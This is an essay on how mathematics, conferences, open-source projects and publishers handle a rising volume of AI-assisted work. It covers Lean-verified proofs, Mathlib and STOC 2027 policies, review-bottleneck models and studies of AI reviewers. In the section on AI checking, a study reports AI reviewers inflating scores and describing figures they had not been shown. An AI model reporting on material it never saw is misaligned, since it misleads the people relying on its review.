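Translating a research proof into Lean used to take specialists months or years. OpenAI's model took 17 hours for the fluid-flow result. Some mathematicians now voluntarily hold their own work to the standard of verification in Lean. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog by two theorists, mentions one who held back a result because Lean hadn't yet verified it.

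### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is a puzzle with *n* variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions. Each condition specifies values for three variables and is met if at least one of them has its specified value. The task is to find out whether some combination of values meets every condition. Trying all the combinations takes about 2^*n* steps.

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It states that for some fixed number *s* above zero, every method of solving 3-SAT needs 2^(*sn*) steps. Better methods might make *s* smaller, but only down to a limit. Researchers used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard too.

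OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis on 26 October 2026 with an algorithm found by an AI, and released a Lean proof. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the number of steps as roughly 2 to the power of *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), leaving out constants and smaller factors. Since log log *n* / √(log *n*) shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, the exponent eventually falls below *sn* for any positive *s*. Anthropic posted its own refutation soon afterward. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Fortnow hadn't checked the proof but wrote that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast".

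### What a person still has to check

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may differ from what its author meant. If the definition of running time in the ETH proof had omitted some steps, the theorem might have been trivially true, and Lean would still have accepted it. Somebody therefore has to read the statement and its definitions, though this is far less work than reading the proof.

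Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, checked the Lean statement within a day. He found in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it correctly expresses the intended result but with a weaker bound on the running time. That bound is still low enough to refute the hypothesis. Anyone who needs the faster running time in OpenAI's paper has to rely on the printed proof.

AI models compared Anthropic's printed proof with the Lean version, according to the company's paper, quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). If the models missed a difference, the theorem would still hold, but readers of the paper might learn an argument with a gap in it.

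Lean also can't check whether a result is new or worth having. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm does no better than trying every combination unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such an input, so the result has no direct practical use, though it matters a great deal to theorists. A reader couldn't learn either fact from the Lean certificate.

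A correct proof may also fail to help people understand why the theorem is true. On Lean Zulip (2025), the Lean community's chat forum, the mathematician Terence Tao distinguished between two outputs of mathematical work, correct proofs and human understanding. People who wrote proofs by hand usually produced both, but a machine may produce only the proof.

OpenAI seems to agree. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organize groups to study them. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams took this on for ETH without payment, and their *Message to the TCS Community on ETH* invited colleagues to join them. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs by 28 October, and Cook (2026) reported another a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

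Few results attract that much help. An AI-generated proof of a minor lemma may be just as correct, but hardly anyone will volunteer to simplify it.

### Mathlib: why correct code may be refused

Volunteers maintain Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, which many other projects build on. Its main version contains only code that compiles without a "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, so a proof must pass the checker to be accepted, but passing is not enough.

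Mathlib has no strict ban on AI. Contributors must explain in the pull request which tools they used and how, vouch for all of the code, and understand whatever the AI wrote. Otherwise, according to its guide, the contribution may have "negative value" because somebody else will have to do the real work. Mathlib requires disclosure so that reviewers know what to look for, since AI tools make different mistakes from people.

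According to the guide, AI-written code fell short of Mathlib's standards "by a large margin" as of March 2026. The complaint was about generality, fit with the rest of the library, style and ease of maintenance. Models have improved greatly since then, but producing more correct proofs wouldn't by itself fix those problems.

Suppose an AI proves a lemma only for real numbers when it also holds for complex numbers. Lean accepts the proof, but the next person who needs the complex version has to prove it again. Or suppose the AI writes its own definition of an object that Mathlib already has. The library's theorems about that object then don't apply to the new version until someone proves the two definitions agree.

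Code added to Mathlib also needs upkeep, because Lean and Mathlib keep changing and code that compiles today may fail after an update. Mathlib's maintainers may therefore reject a whole topic if they have no interest in it, or if mathematics departments don't usually teach or study it.

A pull request joins the review queue once it passes the automated tests. Anyone may comment, a designated reviewer can recommend it, and a maintainer makes the final decision. In September 2025 just under 2,000 pull requests were open. The checker had presumably confirmed that many of them were correct, which suggests that human judgment about everything else is the bottleneck.

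AI could quickly lengthen the queue. In February 2026, Paris told Mathlib's contributors about some 28,800 lines of Lean that AI agents had written under his direction (*Potentially useful results from an AI-assisted formalization*, 2026). He listed the parts that might interest them but did not claim that the code met the library's standards. Mathlib generally doesn't count a change of more than 25 lines as easy to review. Split into 25-line pieces, the whole project would make more than 1,150 pull requests.

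As elsewhere, it is unclear when work counts as AI-generated and needs disclosure. In a January discussion on Lean Zulip (2026), a participant noted that Mathlib had credited Aristotle, an AI prover, as a co-author. Alex Kontorovich, who asked Claude for theorem names and forgotten syntax and pasted in the relevant parts, wondered whether the result was AI-generated or still his own. The answer matters less here than on Wikipedia, since Lean checks the proof in either case.

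Refusal also does less harm than in most other projects. Mathlib suggests that authors publish separate repositories that build on the library, where the code is still available for anyone to check. thequantummilkman, in *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, discusses a proposal for a shared repository with very low initial expectations about quality and upkeep, and would like it to accept files with a "sorry" so that AI could fill the gaps. Such a repository would let Mathlib keep its default-reject rule and lose fewer useful results, but somebody would still have to find those results and keep them working.

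### STOC 2027: show that you understand it

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes the problem its program committee wanted to solve. AI has made it much easier to write a paper that makes progress on an important open problem without understanding the problem, the field or the reasons for studying it. The committee, which has 99 members, voted for five changes:

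| Rule for 2027 | Detail | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Five submissions per author | Applies to everyone listed on a paper | Leave time for proper discussion |
| Named authors | All must be human | People should stand behind their work |
| Public submissions | The organizers post every paper | Discourage unfinished drafts |
| Author video | 20 to 30 minutes, with an author visible | Check that authors understand the result |
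| AI allowed for authors and reviewers | Both must disclose how they used it | Help with research, writing and checking |

*STOC's new rules.*

The rules support one another. In 2026 STOC offered authors optional AI feedback, and had to promise in *LLM feedback* that nobody would store their papers or train a model on them. Once papers are public, reviewers can use an LLM without breaking confidentiality. STOC also suggests that every paper include a paragraph on AI methods, even if the authors used none. If every paper did, authors couldn't hide AI use simply by not mentioning it, as contributors could with the Linux kernel's tag, though authors could still lie.

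STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. Its public list shows 1,665. If three committee members read each paper, each member would have about 50 to read, up from 24. Some papers may since have dropped out, because STOC treats any paper without a video by 16 November as withdrawn.

Submissions to the theory conferences SODA and ITCS had grown by 50% and 66%. Submissions to STOC roughly doubled despite its new rules, although they might have grown even more without them. STOC's five-paper limit can't do much about this growth if it comes from many people who each send one or two papers. The limit is looser than arXiv's monthly limit, but it covers co-authors, so a prolific team can't avoid it by taking turns to submit.

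Authors used to supply only a proof, and referees assumed that whoever wrote it understood it. With the video, authors must also provide evidence that they understand the proof. None of the five changes requires a Lean proof, so referees still have to check most papers for errors, and a clear explanation can help them.

Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits. This goes further than the committee's explanation, in which it describes the paper as the main thing under evaluation. Watching all 1,665 videos once would take about 700 hours, so many authors will probably meet the requirement just by uploading a video.

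### Is understanding a fair thing to demand?

The best argument for the demand is that a conference exists partly so that people can learn from one another. A talk isn't much use if the speaker can't answer basic questions. This justifies testing whoever will speak, even if Lean has verified every line of the proof.

Understanding also matters when institutions use papers to judge people. Lemire (2026), in *AI is breaking the academic sorting machine*, argues that someone who isn't a high-level mathematician can now use AI to produce the equivalent of a good doctoral thesis in a few weeks. If so, a strong paper is weak evidence of its author's ability. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, recommends a statement in which a group of theory faculty ask hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, plus any earlier ones, and to test candidates'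 understanding more thoroughly, for instance in a blackboard talk. Harlev (2026), in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, wants institutions to announce now which kinds of work they will reward, so that people can act on it.

None of this justifies keeping a true theorem out of the literature. If a stranger had submitted the ETH refutation with a hopeless video, a STOC reviewer could have rejected one of the most important results in the field without reading it. That loss is unlikely, because experts would have noticed the result on the public list and the stranger could have found a co-author to explain it. But a useful, less striking result might be lost this way.

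A recorded talk is also a rather weak test of understanding. STOC lets authors use AI to prepare their slides and organize the talk, as long as a person presents it. Suppose a video takes three hours to make for someone who understands the paper and thirty for someone who first has to learn the material. Five videos would take the first person 15 hours and the second 150, which would discourage people from submitting work they don't understand. But if someone can read out an AI-written script convincingly after three hours' preparation, the rule takes no more of their time than it takes from someone who understands the paper.

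Answers to live questions would be harder to fake. Asking them would take too much time for 1,665 papers, but the committee could do it when it was about to accept a paper and doubted that its authors understood it. Fortnow suggests that an AI interview could test how well job candidates understand their research, though he expects departments to feel queasy about it.

Some authors understand their work but present it badly, perhaps because they are nervous or working in a second language. STOC ignores production quality, and its call for papers lets authors ask the chair for an exception to any rule. Reviewers may still confuse fluency with understanding. They can also see the authors' names, and may read a famous researcher's paper more generously than a newcomer's. Checking a proof in Lean avoids this bias but can't show whether the authors understand the proof.

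STOC calls the changes experiments and will announce its decisions on 1 February 2027. FOCS, the field's other leading general conference, is surveying researchers about possible changes until 4 January (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, *FOCS community survey*). The survey is non-binding. In June, STOC's organizers could learn something about the videos by comparing reviewers' opinions of them with how well the speakers answer questions at the conference. But all the speakers will have had papers accepted, so the comparison couldn't show how many good papers the committee had rejected because of a bad talk.

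## How the rules compare as volume grows

Few institutions have an automatic checker like Lean, which verifies mathematical proofs. Most rely on people to judge whether a contribution is good, and their rules differ on who must spend time checking it and what happens if nobody does.

| Rule | Who bears the burden | What they must show | Remedy | Route of appeal | Who pays for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
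| Wikipedia, speedy deletion (G15) | Editor who nominates the page | Only an LLM could have written it, and nobody reviewed it | Immediate deletion | Talk page, administrator, formal review | Nominator and administrator |
| Wikipedia, presumptive removal | Accuser first, then whoever wants to keep the text | A matching history of AI use; then sound text and sources | Reversion, or deletion after five days | Anyone may restore the text and answer for it | Mostly whoever wants to keep it |
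| Grokipedia | Reader who disputes a sentence | Whatever Grok accepts | Grok changes the article | Apparently none | Readers and xAI |
| Stack Overflow | Moderator | One strong sign of AI use, or several weaker ones | Deletion; suspension after a warning | Staff can ask for the moderator's reasons | Volunteer moderators |
| Gentoo | Contributor, but no evidence about the code is enough | A case for exempting the AI tool | Refusal | Ask the council for an exemption | Almost nobody, if contributors admit AI use |
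| LLVM | Contributor | The change is worth more than the time to review it | Refusal | Revise the change and ask again | Contributor first, then reviewers |
| curl, security reports | In practice, the security team | Whether the reported flaw is real | Closed report | MITRE, over entries in the CVE catalogue | Seven maintainers |
| Ghostty | Newcomer | A short explanation that satisfies a maintainer | Software closes the pull request | Ask a maintainer to vouch | Newcomer first, then maintainers |
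| arXiv, computer science surveys | Author | Proof of peer review | Refusal | Appeal to arXiv | Referees elsewhere |
| arXiv, unchecked AI output | Moderator | "Incontrovertible evidence" that nobody checked it | One-year suspension | Appeal to arXiv | Moderator and section chair |
| IETF drafts | Whoever wants the draft adopted | Enough merit for rough consensus | The draft lapses | Revise it and try again | Everyone on the mailing list |
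| Mathlib | Contributor | A proof that Lean accepts, and code the library wants | Refusal | Publish it in a separate repository | Lean for correctness, volunteers for the rest |
| STOC 2027 | Authors | A good result, and a video showing that they understand it | Rejection | Ask the chair for an exception to a rule | Authors and reviewers |

*Who has to prove what under the main rules. The remedy is what happens to the work, or its author, when the case goes against them.*

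The last column matters most when volume rises. Ghostty's newcomers and LLVM's contributors do some of the checking themselves, so they take on part of the work that each new contribution adds, while curl's security team just has more to read.

### When reviewers run out of time

Suppose a project's reviewers can check 100 contributions a month. If 100 arrive, they check them all, so it doesn't matter whether the project accepts or rejects unchecked contributions by default. If 400 arrive, 300 go unchecked, and the project accepts or rejects all of them depending on its default.

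The better default then depends on the share of good contributions in the pile. In the example from the first section, refusing a good contribution wastes four hours and keeping a bad one wastes twelve. If 60% of the 300 are good, refusing them all loses 180 good contributions and wastes 720 hours, while accepting them all lets in 120 bad ones and wastes 1,440. If 80% are good, refusing them all wastes 960 hours and accepting them all wastes 720, so accepting becomes the better default.

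A project that picks neither default gets a backlog. If 300 contributions a month go unread, 3,600 are waiting after a year, and they would take three years to review. For the person whose patch is last in line, the wait amounts to a refusal that nobody decided on.

Reviewers can save more time with the same 100 checks by using them on doubtful contributions and leaving the obviously strong and obviously weak ones unread. With these figures, checking a contribution that has a 75% chance of being good saves three hours on average, compared with the better of accepting or refusing it unread. A check saves 0.8 hours if the chance is 20%, and 0.6 hours if it is 95%.

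Reviewers can also check everything less carefully. This partly happened at a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers until April 2026. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%.

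For every 100 pull requests the company used to receive, it later received 310. People did more real reviewing, commenting on about 65 instead of about 39, but the number of changes merged without any human review rose ninefold, from 11 to 99.

The public evidence is similar but harder to interpret. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub dataset received no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing that took place. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at more than 2,000 repositories belonging to AI developers. People reviewed AI pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may have more to do with who submits AI code than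 with the code. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many coding agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%.

### What the economic models predict

Three models from 2026 describe what happens when producing work becomes easier but checking it doesn't. All three are about research papers, and none has been fitted to data on AI, so they are best read as careful arguments from stated assumptions.

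The break-even formula comes from Kuhle's paper, subtitled *Free to Write, Costly to Read*. Kuhle assumes that readers know each author's reputation and have a fixed amount of attention. When writing takes less effort, more papers compete for that attention, so readers stop checking papers where a check would change little. Without checking, they ignore more authors with weak reputations and trust more authors with strong ones.

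As the effort of writing a paper approaches zero, readers still check the same number of papers, but these become a tiny share of the total. Readers then accept or refuse nearly all papers on reputation alone. With the figures above, the cutoff for acceptance is a 75% chance of being right. Readers would refuse unread everything from a group of newcomers who are right 60% of the time, and accept unread everything from established authors who are right 80% of the time, including the one paper in five that is wrong. If a check took only an hour, they would check papers from both groups.

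Kuhle cites an experiment by Huber and colleagues in which referees read the same paper under different names. When the only name on it was a Nobel laureate's, 23% wanted to reject it, compared with 48% when it had no name and 65% when it had only a junior colleague's. These referees had been asked to read the paper, so the experiment shows that a name affects judgment but doesn't show that busy readers skip unknown authors. The effect could well be larger among people who don't read the paper.

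In the model, AI can also help newcomers. If it reduces the effort of checking by a larger proportion than the effort of writing, readers check more papers and reach authors they used to ignore. A tenfold drop in writing effort with a twofold drop in checking effort would hurt newcomers, while swapping those figures would help them. Formal proof comes close to the second case.

In Achim (2026), *The Verification Bottleneck*, the editor has to infer how reliable an author is from how ambitious the submission is, whereas Kuhle's readers already know each author's reliability. Ambitious work is harder for weaker researchers to produce, so it used to be a useful signal, but AI makes it easier to imitate. The editor can either demand still more ambitious work, which takes longer to review, or stop trying to tell stronger researchers from weaker ones. Either way, reviewers spend more of their time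 on weaker papers.

Achim shows that beyond some point, making papers easier to produce no longer increases the amount of verified knowledge and may reduce it, even under the best possible editorial policy. Reviewers make this worse because they volunteer according to how much their time contributes to science, so they withdraw as the papers they receive get weaker. If the editor could see quality directly, easier production would never reduce verified knowledge. The damage in this model therefore comes from losing a signal of quality, whereas in Kuhle's it comes from volume. Wikipedia's editors and the IETF's participants complain of both problems.

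According to industry figures that Achim cites, researchers accepted 43% of review invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. This decline fits the prediction, but much of the period came before ChatGPT. The number of invitations also more than doubled, so the total number of acceptances may have hardly changed. Less verified knowledge also doesn't necessarily leave everyone worse off, because researchers save time and money when research is easier to produce.

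The third model concerns fees. Fourie (2026) found in *The Price of Submission* that 113 of 500 economics journals charge authors to submit a paper, with a median fee of $143. The share is 68% among the top 50 journals and 2% among the bottom 50. In the model, an author compares the expected gain from trying a journal with the value of going straight to the next-ranked one. Waiting months for a decision already lowers that gain, so a slow journal needs a smaller fee to limit its queue.

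A fee at one journal may send papers elsewhere. It reduces the profession's total reviewing only if authors give up, try fewer journals or switch to journals that ask for fewer reports. If every journal asks for two reports on each paper, an author who is rejected by a top journal and then submits to a lower-ranked one uses four. A fee that leads the author to start at the lower-ranked journal saves two reports, but it saves none if the author tries a different top journal first.

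Fees also favor the authors who value an attempt most, who may not have the best papers. This is a serious problem outside academic publishing. Someone who fixes a bug for an open-source project gains little from having the patch accepted and might not pay even five dollars, while a company that wants a flattering encyclopedia article about itself probably would.

### How each rule scales, and how contributors adapt

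| Rule | If arrivals quadruple | How contributors can adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI work | Admitted AI use takes seconds to refuse, but suspected cases multiply | Hide the AI use |
| Disclosure | Reviewers still have to check everything | Leave the label off, or make it vague |
| Contributor records | Known contributors add little work, and newcomers wait or go unread | Build a record from easy contributions |
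| Caps per person | Each person's total stays fixed, but the number of people can grow | Rotate submitters, or put more into each submission |
| Fees | Revenue rises with arrivals, but the supply of reviewers may not | Pay if enough is at stake, or go elsewhere |
| Automated review | Cheap enough to run on everything | Run the same tool first and fix only what it flags |

*How six kinds of rule respond to volume.*

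The rules can be compared by the load they put on reviewers, which Naito defines as the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one takes. If the load grows by a constant percentage every year, recruiting reviewers or cutting the load once only delays overload. At 30% annual growth and otherwise fixed capacity, doubling the number of reviewers delays it by 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in the load delays it by only 11.4 years. At arXiv's recent growth of 55%, doubling the number of moderators would delay it by about 19 months if the time per paper stayed the same.

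A fixed limit on the total number of submissions stops that growth. But arXiv's limit applies to each person, so the total can keep rising as more people submit. The total reached a record in the limit's first month. Limits on numbers also encourage people to put more into each submission. Naito therefore proposes measuring load by features such as a document's length and number of citations, and making anyone who exceeds the limit wait. In a simulation, this postponed overload by a median of three years compared with adding reviewers alone. But the parameter ranges were assumptions, and the advantage disappeared in most of the simulated cases if the effect on load wore off within about six years.

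Disclosure rules reduce reviewers' work the least. Naito points out that if nobody can verify disclosures at scale, reviewers have to treat every submission as possibly machine-generated. Honest labels have other uses, but an institution short of reviewers can't rely on them to reduce its workload.

Checking contributor records scales best, because looking up a name takes seconds. It disadvantages newcomers, though, and Kuhle's result suggests that the disadvantage grows with volume even if nobody intends it. Records may also become less informative. A history of twenty accepted fixes used to represent months of effort, but someone with a coding agent may be able to collect them in a weekend. The fixes could all be correct and still be weak evidence of how that person would handle a difficult change.

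A ban on AI-generated work reduces reviewers' load mainly by turning away people who admit to using AI. As more good work involves AI, the ban saves reviewers more time, but it also turns away more good work and gives more people a reason not to disclose their AI use. Ghostty's introductions and arXiv's endorsements avoid this problem because a contributor can meet the requirement without mentioning AI. Both depend on someone having time to read a request, but reading a few sentences takes much less time than reviewing a patch or a paper.

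### Does more output mean worse output?

Many of these rules are based on the assumption that the additional contributions are worse than earlier ones. If they aren't, a stricter default mainly excludes more good work.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, merged pull requests per developer roughly doubled, but the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, so people hadn't reached the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository.

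The share of contributions reversed stayed constant as volume grew, which is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But a contribution is reversed only if somebody notices a problem, and fewer people were looking. A constant share of a growing total also means more reversals. The contributors were employees with colleagues and managers, and the company gave them unlimited access to AI tools, so their results are weak evidence about strangers who send one patch and don't return.

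Open-source projects are closer to that situation. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) compared repositories before and after they adopted AI coding tools and found no broad decline in quality. Test results stayed stable. Bug fixes became a larger share of changes, but apparently because the total number of changes fell.

Even if the extra work is correct, people may have little use for it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Those who had adopted all three generations of AI coding tools made 180% more commits (saved changes) than they otherwise would have. They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases. More new apps appeared in several large app stores, but total use of new apps did not rise, and a growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience.

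Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether these apps are poor or whether users haven't found them yet. Either explanation matters to a reviewer. In the break-even formula, a correct contribution that few people need has low value but takes just as long to check as a widely needed one. LLVM's rule that a change must be worth the time it takes to review addresses this problem, unlike a rule that tests only correctness.

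Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) comes closer to measuring what maintainers want. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, and the criteria for whether they would merge a solution. A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and the rest get a weighted score. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at the October launch, at 45.5%, and Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

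These scores are average marks, not the share of changes that maintainers would merge. An attempt that misses any essential criterion scores zero, and none can score above 100%, so if all attempts count equally, at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's must have met every essential criterion. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, designed the tasks to be hard and to leave some requirements unstated. A competent person using the same model on a routine bug would presumably do much better.

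Human work doesn't always pass review either. For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-generated pull requests and 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. Some standards may have changed since the original decisions, but a rule that requires AI work to be perfect is stricter than the standard projects have applied to people.

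Volume and quality can change independently. At curl, the number of reports doubled in 2025 while the share of good ones fell by two-thirds. In 2026 the number doubled again, but that share recovered. A project that set its default rule by volume alone would have treated the two years alike. It would do better to check a small random sample each month, including some contributions that it would otherwise accept or refuse unread.

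### Can AI do the checking?

If software could check contributions as cheaply as it writes them, the shortage of reviewers would end. AI review is cheap. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches to the web framework Django. A review cost about nine cents on average with Opus, the largest model, and about half a cent with Haiku, the smallest.

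The reviews were not reliable enough for a final decision. All 90 patches had passed standard tests, but stricter checks showed that 55 were wrong. Opus accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort, and no other model or setting had a lower rate. The models rejected good patches less often, in 27 of 315 reviews (about 9%) across all settings.

Such a reviewer can still be useful. Shen and colleagues calculate that about 17% of the Django patches that pass the standard tests are wrong. Of 100 such patches, the reviewer would stop about nine of the 17 wrong ones and reject about seven of the 83 good ones. Using the earlier figures, stopping the wrong patches saves 108 hours and rejecting the good ones loses 28. But eight wrong patches would still get through, which is too many for software where one error can do great harm.

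The patches were also difficult by design, and the labels are open to dispute. For 32 of the 55 patches labeled wrong, the original request may not have required the behavior the stricter test checked. The lead author's company makes an AI code review tool, so it had no obvious reason to make the results look bad.

The results are similar for scientific papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints and tested twelve AI reviewers. Their own system found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 77% in machine learning, and GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 61% and 81%. Gemini 3.1 Pro with a one-sentence prompt found only 12% in astrophysics. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the problems reported in clean copies were false alarms. Readers therefore can't tell much from an institution's announcement of "AI review"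 unless it names the model and the instructions.

Errors about what a cited paper says were the hardest to find. In astrophysics, the researchers' system caught 47% of them because it had to retrieve and read the cited papers, and no other system caught more than 27%. Wiki Education found the same kind of error in more than two-thirds of the Wikipedia articles it checked. An AI reviewer for Wikipedia would need access to the sources, many of which are in books or behind paywalls.

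AI reviewers can score higher than human reviewers when experts rate their individual criticisms. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. It made more incorrect criticisms than that reviewer, but its correct ones were more often important and well supported. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones no human reviewer had raised.

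*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that AI reviewers missed errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they hadn't been shown. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), three models rated 300 conference submissions. They rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but didn't reproduce the human reviewers' distinction between ordinary accepted papers and those chosen for talks. Such ratings may be good enough for deciding which submissions people should read first, but not which to publish.

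Adding more AI reviewers helps less if they all miss the same problems. Kim and colleagues found a 21% overlap between the criticisms of different AI reviewers, compared with 3% between human reviewers. Five models may therefore produce a much narrower range of criticisms than five human referees.

It also matters whether the reviewer is the model that wrote the work. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), one model wrote code and the same or another model reviewed and revised it:

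| Writer | Reviewer | Failures fixed | Working solutions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 |

*Effect of review on AI-written code.*

GPT-5.5's reviews considerably improved its own code but made Claude's worse, which shared blind spots alone can't explain. Claude was the stronger writer in this test, so the reviewer's ability seems to have mattered at least as much as its independence. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) gives more support to independence, reporting that one review by the same model plus one by a different model found more defects than two by the same model. Small, cheap models, however, were no help as outside reviewers.

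Kuhle's model shows how shared errors could affect a whole field. Suppose that independent papers on some question are right 80% of the time, and that the remaining papers repeat an AI's answer. If the AI is wrong, a summary of the majority view is still correct as long as fewer than 37.5% of papers repeat the AI's answer. If the AI also acts as referee and accepts only half of the papers that disagree with it, that limit falls to about 17%. If it accepts fewer than a quarter of them, its mistakes become the majority view in the published literature even if nobody used it to write.

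The real world is less extreme, because an AI referee can follow an argument and may accept a dissenting paper for good reasons. Kuhle's remedy is an unrefereed preprint server, where dissenting papers stay visible. An institution that uses AI review could similarly keep whatever the AI rejects where the public can find it.

**Contributors can use the same tool.** Fourie (2026), in *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation*, asks whether a journal should reject the papers its referees can't get to or let a quick tool decide. In Fourie's example, referees read a quarter of the papers, and the tool passes 75% of the good papers and 20% of the bad ones.

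If 60 of 100 papers are good, rejecting the unread ones would lose 45 good papers. Using the tool instead would accept about 34 of those, along with six bad papers. If only 20 are good, it would accept 11 good papers and 12 bad ones. If each good paper refused loses four hours and each bad one accepted loses twelve, using the tool loses less time than rejecting all unread papers when more than 44% of papers are good.

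Fourie's own measure is how much more readers value a paper with the journal's approval than one without it, and it gives a similar cutoff of 41%. Above that level, a journal that rejects good papers unread makes its approval worth less, because readers know many unapproved papers are good too. This measures what approval is worth to an author, and Fourie is clear that it doesn't measure the benefit to science.

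However, authors can run the tool themselves and fix whatever it flags without improving the research. If this takes little enough effort, every paper passes, good or bad, and the cutoff in hours rises from 44% to 75%, the same as for accepting papers unread. Wikipedia's volunteers have already seen people use their published list of AI signs in this way. Tests of substance, such as running the code, suffer less from this than tests of appearance, because contributors who use a tool to find and fix real errors are doing what the institution wants.

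Human reviewers also have to check what the tool reports. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments on a pull request are valid. The study found no evidence that AI review removes the difficulties caused by AI-driven volume. Overloaded teams may be the most likely to adopt AI review, so the finding doesn't show that the tools fail.

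### Which conditions favor each default

Serious harm can favor either default, depending on whether it comes from accepting a bad contribution or ignoring a good one. A flawed internet standard may stay in devices for years, so the IETF is right to adopt a standard only after someone has made the case for it. If curl's team ignores a real security flaw, attackers may exploit it, so the team has good reason to look at every report unless someone shows that the report is worthless.

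Accepting contributions is also less risky if a project can easily remove bad ones, and refusing them is less risky if authors can easily resubmit and usually do.

Accepting contributions unread is justified only if enough of them are good, and the share required rises with the harm a bad one does. That share is 75% in the earlier example, but 99% if keeping a bad contribution does a hundred times as much harm as refusing a good one. Few institutions know their actual share that precisely, so when the required share is this high, they should either check contributions or refuse them.

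The default matters much less when the check is quick and reliable. Before debating a stricter rule, a project might therefore consider automating part of the check, as curl does by running about 200 test jobs on each pull request. If the rest of the check is slow, the default will decide most cases, even if nobody chose it for that purpose.

Rising volume can also change which rule is best even when quality stays the same, because the people who repair mistakes run out of time too. Suppose an encyclopedia publishes articles unread and half of them are good. A good article is a gain of four hours, while a bad one is a loss of one hour if a volunteer fixes it promptly and twelve if nobody does. Volunteers have 100 hours a month for repairs. With 100 new articles a month, they fix all 50 bad ones, and the encyclopedia has a net gain of 150 hours. With 400, they fix 100 bad articles and leave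 another 100 in place, for a net loss of 500 hours. A default-reject rule that relies on appeals has the same weakness, since the volunteers who would hear the appeals are usually the ones who are already overloaded.
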